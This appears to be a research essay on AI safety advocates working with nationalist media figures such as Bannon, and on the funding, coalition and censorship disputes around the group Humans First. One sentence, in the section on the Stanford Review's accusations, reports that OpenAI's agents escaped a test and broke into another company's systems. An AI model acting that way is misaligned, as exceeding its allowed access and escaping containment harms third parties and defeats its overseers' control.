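The critic in the LessWrong thread also suggested researchers who study bias and unfairness in algorithms as allies. These researchers already distrust the industry, and the critic expected many of them to support technical safety work and protections for ordinary people whose labor the economy no longer needed. National conservatives shared fewer of these aims, and Miller had mocked government payments to the unemployed as communism. The critic said advocates could ally with both groups, neither, or the one that agreed with them more, but that choosing the one that agreed less looked like political bias.

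A supporter of the alliance replied that conservatives had far more power at the time, and that only two of the eleven concerns in The Verge's article were about protecting jobs or industries from AI. The critic answered that almost none of the eleven were directly about AI safety, and that restricting the use of AI in certain settings might not slow its development. Oliver Habryka, who leads the organization that runs LessWrong, said that none of the other issues mattered much compared with not building human-level AI.

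If Habryka is right, whether a partner would support a halt matters far more than how many beliefs the two groups share. On that test, Bannon did better than many people on the left, because he signed the call for a prohibition and takes AI's power seriously. A commenter on *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* complains that much of the left considers AI a scam, and people who think AI doesn't work have little reason to fear it.

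*The current AI strategic landscape* recommends "supportive non-coordination," in which everyone campaigns honestly for what they already believe. Its author does not want to pretend to be conservative or make conservatives pretend to be leftists. Humans First, the group Allen left *War Room* to help start, ended up close to this arrangement by accident. The left and right could not share an organization for more than a few months, so they campaigned separately.

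### The quarrel over a popular movement

Talk show interviews are one way to build public support, and some people in the field think advocates should not try to build it at all. The policy writer Anton Leicht made this case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in early September 2025. He argued that warnings about losing control of AI had never mobilized many people by themselves, so organizers would have to rely on anger about jobs, inequality and the environment.

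Leicht expected the borrowed causes to take over. Useful safety policy changes as the technology does, and a movement that formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Supporters tend to see a change of goals as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. When leaders can't show progress on safety, causes with more obvious victories become more attractive.

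Leicht also feared that organizers would spoil the support AI safety already had. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove the ban on state AI laws, and he thought the pressure on them worked because it was plainly genuine. Bannon's campaign was far larger than anything by PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt AI development, so opponents could not dismiss the callers as the result of AI safety funding. Leicht argued that politicians care little about 5,000 organized voters unless those voters reflect a wider mood. He preferred groups that speak for one constituency on one issue, such as the youth organization Encode.

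Transformer argued the opposite in April 2026, saying that the field had tried closed-door persuasion for years and had left an opening for lobbyists and populists. The public ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, so getting it onto the agenda might require a coalition with other causes. Alexander McCoy, who was then organizing the left for Humans First, told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centers were the "symptoms" and unaccountable investors were the disease. Leicht replied that a movement about everything would drop extinction once bargaining began. He also conceded that insiders and the public understood AI very differently and that he had no solution.

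Humans First's history supports much of Leicht's warning. People on the right called it a front, and it drifted to data centers and visa restrictions. McCoy left soon after defending the broad coalition to Transformer. But Humans First also organized the May letter, which made a useful demand.

Transformer's plan had less to offer the right. It presented Sanders as the natural ally because his politics had always been about unaccountable billionaires. One reader warned that this would make stopping the AI race just another left-wing cause, which could not move a right-wing administration. The reader compared AI to Senator Mike Lee's plan to sell public land, where opposition from MAGA supporters had been crucial. The case for seeking ordinary supporters is therefore also a case for going on *War Room*, since many of the supporters an advocate needs are Republicans.

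### Rhetoric and violence

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The man had written online about the danger of extinction and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment."

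Transformer suggested that such an attack may have been foreseeable because safety advocates had raised the alarm before building a movement that could turn fear into political action. It noted that decades of dire climate warnings had not led to comparable violence against oil executives. But the suspect had already found a protest group, which apparently did not satisfy him. The climate comparison is also imperfect because the extinction argument describes a sudden catastrophe that a handful of companies could cause. A single case can't show how often warnings lead to violence, and nothing links this suspect to a nationalist show.

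The AI safety field has had trouble with the language of its own spokesmen. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement, and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced in which he said a "proper reaction" to the AI race would be to "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down." Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

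Miller wants people to shun AI developers, and says that stigma is not violence. Habryka also favored heavy social penalties, but only for people responsible for building superintelligence. Miller's original target, anyone "associated" with it, could include people trying to stop it. Miller largely agreed with this correction. Habryka also called Miller's social media posts overly aggressive. On the day an assassin killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Miller replied that only physical attacks should be called aggressive. Habryka briefly looked for a post that clearly called for violence and found none.

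*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* discusses a less direct route, in which hostility around AI leads to conflict and then catastrophe. It acknowledges that it is hard to judge how much a given statement contributes to this, or whether open discussion does more good than harm. The setting should still affect the judgment. Bannon has talked about beheading officials, so a guest who calls developers evil on his program has less control over what comes next than one who says it on a philosophy podcast. Soares's usual argument carries less of this risk because it doesn't depend on anyone being evil.

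### The coalition that could say no

By the summer of 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which was a better test of Leicht's views on alliances. The bill would have turned the strictest state rules for the most advanced AI into federal law and given the government's AI testing center more money. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

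Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. In *The Flood*, Leicht partly blamed the alliance that had defeated the ban on state laws a year earlier. He called it "almost impossibly broad," with members who in 2016 might have been at the Democratic convention or on the editorial board of Breitbart News. Such an alliance is good at blocking proposals, but its child safety campaigners, unions and populists would never give up state laws in exchange for rules about the most advanced models. Safety groups that depended on them therefore could not easily take the deal.

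This supports Leicht's earlier warning that a coalition's demands are hard to change. He liked the draft, so he isn't a neutral judge, and he admits that it would probably have failed anyway and that waiting for a better offer was a reasonable bet. The episode also counts against another of his warnings. In 2025 he feared that organizers would make public support easy to dismiss, but a year later he complained that lawmakers might be too afraid of the coalition to propose a compromise.

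Leicht also described a danger that neither side of the LessWrong dispute had expected, which was that politicians would avoid taking a position on AI. Rival political groups spent heavily for and against Alex Bores, who campaigned for AI safety in a Democratic primary in New York. Bores lost despite the $19 million that Leicht says was spent on his behalf. Leicht reports that congressional leaders began advising members to take no position on AI. In 2026, politicians who stayed silent may have been a bigger obstacle than a party united against safety.

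Leicht proposed more separate organizations, each able to explain AI safety to its own political camp, because a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate. He opposed building a movement, but his reasoning is a good argument for sending someone to talk to Bannon's audience. An interview also avoids the problem he found in the coalition, because Tegmark can explain the danger on *War Room* and still support a compromise that Bannon hates. An organization that depends on Bannon's followers would have to consult them first.

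## What do critics on the right and the left say about these guests?

Few critics outside the AI safety field have faulted a particular guest for going on a nationalist show. They mostly write about related subjects, such as the donors who support safety groups, the campaign group Humans First, and *War Room*'s other content. Critics on the right think rich liberals are using conservatives to slow AI down. Critics on the left suspect that Republicans, or the AI companies themselves, are using people with sincere worries.

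### The Dossier's charge

In March 2026, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel made the right's main accusation in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an essay in The Dossier. "Astroturf" means a campaign that wealthy backers have disguised as a popular movement. Schachtel argues that employees of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which depends on money from effective altruists, created Humans First because conservatives would never trust a group openly run by Bay Area progressives. He says they recruited Joe Allen of *War Room* to make it look conservative. He calls Humans First "a censorship vehicle" meant to control what AI systems may say.

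The essay reached far more people than Humans First had. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, shared it on X half an hour into the group's New York town hall, when about 75 people were in the church. His post got more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, called the essay "troubling."

Schachtel is right about who founded Humans First. Transformer found the same, and Schmad (2026), in *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion*, reviewed the records for Fox News and found CAIS staff listed as the group's first employees. Humans First didn't deny this, and one of its organizers, Jeremy Ornstein, told NBC about the start-up loan. But Schachtel says the website left the founders out, and a group that claims to speak for everyday people should have named them.

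He is roughly right about the money too. He says CAIS has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the grantmaking organization of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, put the total at more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists the grants to CAIS that appear in tax filings for 2023 and 2024.

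| Donor | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation | $9,185,729 | 2023 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $2,505,740 | 2023–2024 |
| Georgetown University | $360,869 | 2024 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | $333,333 | 2024 |
| Five smaller donors | $607,000 | 2023–2024 |

Moskovitz's foundation gave 71 percent of this money. The Silicon Valley foundation passes on gifts from many people, so some of its share could also have come from him.

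Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given CAIS anything for several years and that her group had taken no money from him. The filings show no grant from his foundation in 2024, which fits the first claim. The second is true only in a narrow sense, because CAIS lent Humans First its start-up money and depended so heavily on Moskovitz that it could hardly show that none of the loan came from him.

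Schachtel has less support for calling Max Tegmark "a prominent EA leader" and Tegmark's institute EA-funded. The Future of Life Institute's *Frequently asked questions* page denies any affiliation with effective altruism and says the institute is funded by an endowment that Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, donated in 2021 without conditions. Whether that is effective altruist money depends on how one classifies Buterin. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping these groups, counts among the movement's donors both Buterin and Jaan Tallinn of Skype, who sits on the institute's board.

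Schachtel's essay mentions Tegmark because he invited Allen to the meetings that led to the Pro-Human declaration, but it doesn't mention his interviews with Bannon and Beck. Schachtel concedes that the two hosts' fears may be genuine, and says the organizers "harvested" views the hosts already held. One of his readers wrote more harshly that Beck should be ashamed of falling for a trap.

Allen rejected the charge. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," he told NBC, adding that he had been doing this for years and that nobody would tell him what to say. He was attacking transhumanism on *War Room* long before he met anyone from CAIS, which supports his account. CAIS replied on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better," although its largest donor is part of that movement.

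### From funding to censorship

Schachtel has much less evidence for the claim about censorship. He cites no bill, grant agreement or proposed rule that would restrict speech. He says that when groups like these describe AI content as harmful, their definition "has historically tracked in one direction," but he gives no example.

The demands on record concern matters other than censorship, such as AI companies' political money, model testing and the secret data center deals that Humans First opposes. The Pro-Human declaration says that AI should protect individual liberty and preserve self-governance, as Attack of the Fanboy reported. Such promises are easy to make, so Kremer's history is probably better evidence that the group does not seek censorship. When she took it over, she attacked the technology companies for removing Trump from their platforms and silencing people who questioned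 the official account of Covid.

A better argument than Schachtel's is that an agency that must approve models before release could withhold approval because it disliked a model's answers. Politicians do care about those answers. Curtis (2026), in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, notes with approval that Trump's AI Action Plan included an executive order against "woke" AI.

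But whoever held office would then be the censor. Schachtel asserts that the people who recruited conservatives would control the whole system, without explaining how they would get that control from a Republican president. Trump's officials would be unlikely to hand it over. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026.

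The donors who helped start Humans First don't seem to control it very tightly either. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left, and notes that some have advocated open borders. By October 2026, however, Humans First wanted visa restrictions.

Schachtel has an interest of his own, because according to Transformer he is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group that supports Trump's AI agenda. But most of the facts he gives about the founding are right.

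### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks had made a broader version of the accusation in November 2025, when he said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. He relied on Weiss-Blatt's research, which traces more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk to a small circle of donors. He also cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, said AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

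The spending is real, and some of it goes to persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an event in Berkeley where video makers who usually cover romance novels, climate change or tech tips learned how to tell their audiences that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. A viewer might reasonably want to know who trained the person who made the video.

Sacks's comparison with China doesn't show that the money changed Americans' minds, because the two countries differ in far more than the amount donors spend on AI warnings. What people fear is also a problem for his theory. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If the donors were trying to buy public opinion, they did little to spread the fear they cared about most. Adelstein also pointed out that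 wealthy people's belief in a danger is no argument against it.

Open Philanthropy replied to Sacks that it believes technology has drastically improved human life and that it supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks. Weiss-Blatt's own map shows hundreds of separate universities, nonprofits and blogs. She calls the network top-down, while Adelstein calls it "more fragmented and less sinister." Groups can depend on the same few donors without taking orders from them, though a group that hopes for another grant may do what it thinks the donor wants without being told.

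Estimates of the total vary widely with what people count. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, put it at $5.9 billion over six years, but included left-of-center political causes and general grantmaking. It also reported that the movement had hired about half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms as "cover." Groups in Washington commonly hire lobbyists who know the party in power, and the AI industry does too. Josh Vlasto, the spokesman for the industry's main political committee, used to advise the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, so judging groups by their staff's past employers would make that committee a left-wing front too. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that Vlasto called the Democratic candidate Alex Bores a catspaw of effective altruism.

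Later accusations rest more heavily on personal ties. *The Stanford Review*, a conservative student paper, set out to show that effective altruists had planned the push for a slowdown in AI. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, examined the two nonprofits that supported a July open letter from AI company employees. Page Hedley, a leader of one of them, was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from a fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in 2022, so the money must have arrived well before Hedley did. Wang also notes that another leader, Steven Adler, donated to a political committee that gets most of its money indirectly from Anthropic. This doesn't show that Anthropic supported Adler, only that both supported the same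 committee.

Wang documents that many of these people know each other and share a philosophy. That would probably be true whether or not anyone had planned the summer's events, because people who fear the same thing tend to end up at the same conferences. The events also had obvious causes of their own. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems, which was enough to get Congress's attention without a donor's help.

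Fox News reported that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists, including a chapter of the Illinois Green Party, for Kremer's July protests against data centers. Curtis, writing for the conservative site Townhall, said instead that such people were "behind" Humans First. Transformer's account suggests that they took part because Humans First had invited local groups to sign up, and opponents of data centers come from every party. The Republican consultant Logan Dobson said, apparently incorrectly, that AI had generated the protesters in one of the group's photographs.

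Not everyone on the right accepts these theories. Dragu (2026) mocked the idea that people who don't want a data center in their neighborhood are acting for foreign actors and leftist billionaires, in *Data Center Gaslighting*, an article for *The New American*, a magazine well to the right of most Republicans. Forlini reports that critics see the attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to laws, and that this anxiety seems to have grown since the attacks began. In a *Politico* poll, 63 percent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

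### Jobs and redistribution

Wynton Hall of the conservative outlet Breitbart News has also warned *War Room*'s audience that people are using fear of AI job losses to promote redistribution. His criticism of how they exploit that fear would apply even if AI did eliminate millions of jobs.

There is something to it. Bernie Sanders warns about AI and also wants the public to own part of the companies. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, called that proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization. Some of the guests also talk about who would get the money if machines did the work, as Tegmark did on *Democracy Now!*

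But Hall's warning doesn't fit these guests well. Geoffrey Miller attacked universal government payments at NatCon. Nate Soares wants nobody to build superintelligence, so there would be no profits from it to redistribute. The warning fits Bannon better, because he would raise taxes on the wealthy. Hall and Bannon are partly continuing an old disagreement about how far conservatives should use the state against business.

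Sacks's more substantial argument is about China. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he thought pessimism about AI could make the United States lose its lead. Unlike the talk of propaganda money, this argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives or funding, because even a sincere and independent movement could slow American companies while Chinese ones continued. Guests have to answer it by arguing for an international agreement or by arguing that winning the race would be fatal.

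### Laws that Republicans would enforce

The left's most detailed criticism comes from Spitfire News, whose reporter attended the New York town hall. She noted that Democrats usually have to supply votes for bipartisan technology bills but get little say in how officials apply them. Any federal law the left helped Humans First pass would probably take effect under Trump, and officials like Ron DeSantis could enforce any state laws.

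Her main example is a bill called the Kids Online Safety Act. Its Republican co-sponsor, Senator Marsha Blackburn, had strongly hinted that its purpose was to keep children from becoming transgender by limiting what they could read on the subject. At the town hall, a Humans First organizer praised Blackburn's plan for national AI rules as an attempt to hold the industry accountable. A progressive in the audience could therefore have come to support a politician who would use the same kind of power against people the progressive wanted to protect.

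Officeholders enforce laws, but any claim about how they would use a particular AI law is a prediction. The risk of misuse depends on how much discretion the law gives them. A rule against content that harms children leaves a great deal to interpretation, while a ban on training systems above a certain size leaves less because inspectors can count chips. The approval system that Kremer's group asked Trump for falls between the two, and an administration could use it to punish a company it disliked.

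The reporter's second objection is to identity checks. To enforce the parental permission rule in Florida's proposed AI Bill of Rights, companies would have to know which users are children, which would probably mean asking adults to upload identification too. She points out that hackers have already stolen such data on tens of thousands of people. Nearly everyone at the town hall raised a hand when the organizers asked who was worried about mass surveillance, yet the group was asking them to support a bill that would probably require more of it. When she asked Allen about the backlash to age verification, he dismissed it as "bullshit."

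This is a stronger free speech objection than anything in The Dossier, because people may say less to a chatbot that knows their legal name. But it is an objection to a child safety bill. The extinction argument doesn't require that bill, and Soares could get everything he wants without anyone showing identification to a chatbot. The objection applies to advocates only when they join a coalition that wants such laws.

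### The smokescreen charge

Spitfire News also suggests that talk of extinction may help the companies. The charge goes back to early 2024, when Borderlon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that CAIS and another nonprofit, the Center for AI Policy, had begun lobbying Congress directly. Critics called this "a well-funded smokescreen to head off regulation and competition." CAIS and the other groups disputed the charge.

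Such a smokescreen could work in several ways. Lawmakers focused on extinction may neglect existing harms, or they may write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. The metro advertisements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the Spitfire reporter wonder about a third possibility, that the warnings were reverse psychology intended to make the government let big companies do whatever it takes to save everyone.

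Some facts support the suspicion. OpenAI's nonprofit gave the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) $333,333 in 2024, and Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic. CAIS announced in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) that it had hired Kim from Musk's AI company, where he had worked on the Grok models. But OpenAI's gift was less than 3 percent of CAIS's recorded grants in those two years. The two nonprofits each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023, far less than Leading the Future later raised for the industry's side.

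Tegmark's institute fits the theory even less well, because it says it takes no donations from AI companies. It also kept industry executives out of the meetings that produced the Pro-Human declaration. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, called their exclusion "a very deliberate design choice," according to AIChief, because companies tend to dominate such gatherings.

The guests' demands are the best evidence against the charge that their warnings serve AI companies. A company seeking protection from competitors would want rules that only it could meet, but the halt that Soares wants would end the main business of every leading AI company. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backs Leading the Future, which has attacked candidates who campaign for AI safety. He would have little reason to pay for that if the guests' warnings helped his company.

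Anthropic is a harder case because it pays for political work on the other side. Moderate rules might suit it, and it would benefit if lawmakers saw it as the responsible company. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Sacks sees the same movement as the industry's enemy. Both are partly right, because effective altruists have funded the companies' critics and also worked for the companies.

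The reverse psychology theory fails if officials accept the book's whole argument, because a government that believed it would not help anyone build superintelligence. The theory is more plausible if officials come to believe that superintelligence is near and enormously powerful, but not that it is uncontrollable, because they may then decide to get it first. The economist Daron Acemoglu described a similar effect on investors when he told Salon that such talk helps companies raise money. Both effects could occur without a plot, and Soares could contribute to them while sincerely believing what he says.

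AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights group, also makes its criticism without accusing anyone of bad faith. It argues that a scenario in which everyone dies makes every other problem look small, and that people who warn of such a disaster can claim money and attention now because they say it must be prevented in advance. It cites OpenAI's grants for research on aligning superhuman AI. On nationalist shows, however, the hosts usually moved from extinction to jobs, children and the power of AI companies.

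The Spitfire reporter found the people at the town hall thoughtful and was glad Humans First had brought them together. She did not conclude that the companies had fooled everyone.

### What else *War Room* broadcasts

One objection is that a respectable guest legitimizes a show or movement, even if the guest says nothing false. When critics call the show fringe, the host can point to an MIT professor who appeared on it.

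The progressive group Media Matters has documented much of what else airs on Steve Bannon's show. Its *Steve Bannon and guest both praise Nick Fuentes' rhetorical skills* (2025) presents a clip from 18 November, less than four weeks after Tegmark's interview, in which Bannon discusses Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist who has denied the Holocaust. Mark Mitchell of the polling firm Rasmussen says that Fuentes is a troll but makes a better case for Catholic Christianity than most politicians do. Bannon then praises Fuentes for soundly beating the conservative writer Dinesh D'Souza in a debate about Israel, saying that Fuentes had studied and "brought the receipts."

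Bannon was praising Fuentes's debating, and his comment that "we're trying to figure out how to play it" suggests he was still deciding how closely to associate with him. But Bannon also credited Fuentes with knowledge and facts about Israel, and Fuentes's antisemitism is the main reason to distrust him on that subject.

An older record, *Steve Bannon’s War Room podcast is a platform for QAnon* (Horowitz, 2021), is longer and less careful. It lists about fifty guests and co-hosts with links to QAnon, the conspiracy theory that a secret ring of child abusers controls the government. Some openly promoted the theory, while others had only appeared on a program that did. Horowitz concedes that Bannon's show did not discuss "Q," the theory's anonymous leader. The most damaging evidence in the article is Bannon's statement in October 2020 that part of the believers' case "at least appears directionally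 to be correct." Bannon later called QAnon an FBI operation, and later still complained that the press smeared its believers. The article now links to a March 2026 clip in which the guest Frank Gaffney claims that "Sharia supremacists" in Texas may have dogs killed.

These records show what the program is like, but they don't show that a scientist's visit makes viewers believe more of what it says. Horowitz wanted Apple, Google and the streaming service Pluto TV to stop distributing the show; he wasn't asking guests to stay away. Losing those distributors would probably matter far more than whether one physicist accepts an invitation.

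The Argument's *A tale of two ballrooms* (2025) makes the liberal case against such alliances more directly. Its writer attended both the NatCon where Miller spoke and a conference of the Abundance movement, which wants government to make it easier to build homes and infrastructure. The writer praises Abundance for working with libertarians and Republicans who respect property rights, but says the nationalist right's only consistent goal is to destroy liberal values, and that to ally with it is "to court self-destruction."

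Speakers at NatCon gave that writer some support. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute compared the technology executives in Trump's coalition to the serpent in the Garden of Eden, and moments later said that conservatives should want all of them because "politics is about addition." She called short-term alliances necessary and warned against being naive about them. AI safety advocates who join nationalists in a campaign should expect nationalists to make the same calculation about them.

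Neither Media Matters nor *The Argument* names an AI guest in these pieces. Spitfire News criticizes the reasoning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and mentions that its author had called a Humans First meeting at Harvard "hopeful stuff," but doesn't mention interviews on nationalist programs. The attacks on named guests came mostly from people in the safety field, who argued over Miller's talk, and from conservative sites that accused Jacob Coxon of hiding a publicist. Many progressives may not know that Tegmark was on *War Room*.

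### Who is using whom

Schachtel and the Spitfire reporter both describe a coalition in which one side supplies the people and the other ends up with the power. Schachtel thinks the donors and their experts would hold that power once a law passed, while the reporter thinks Trump and DeSantis would. The reporter's answer is more convincing in the short term, because elected officials choose who enforces a law. Schachtel's could look better later if a new administration staffed its AI agency with people from the organizations that had asked for one.

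There is some evidence for critics on each side in the record of Humans First. The May letter, signed by Trump's allies, asked for government testing of AI models, which the side of the debate that includes the group's incubator had long wanted. That fits Schachtel's remark, quoted by the Washington Examiner, that one can "change the wrapper on a product." But the group also pushed out its left wing and adopted Bannon's positions on China and immigration, as a progressive skeptic might have predicted.

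Kremer appears in both kinds of criticism. The Washington Examiner asked whether she was the "witting or unwitting" conservative face of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Horowitz's list includes her because she appeared on *War Room* in November 2020 and on a QAnon channel the next day. Kremer told Transformer that she did not know what effective altruism was until recently, and that she is not for sale. Critics could call her a tool of the left or a figure of the far right, depending on which of her associations they count. Her letter to Trump is better evidence of what she wants from AI policy than those associations are.
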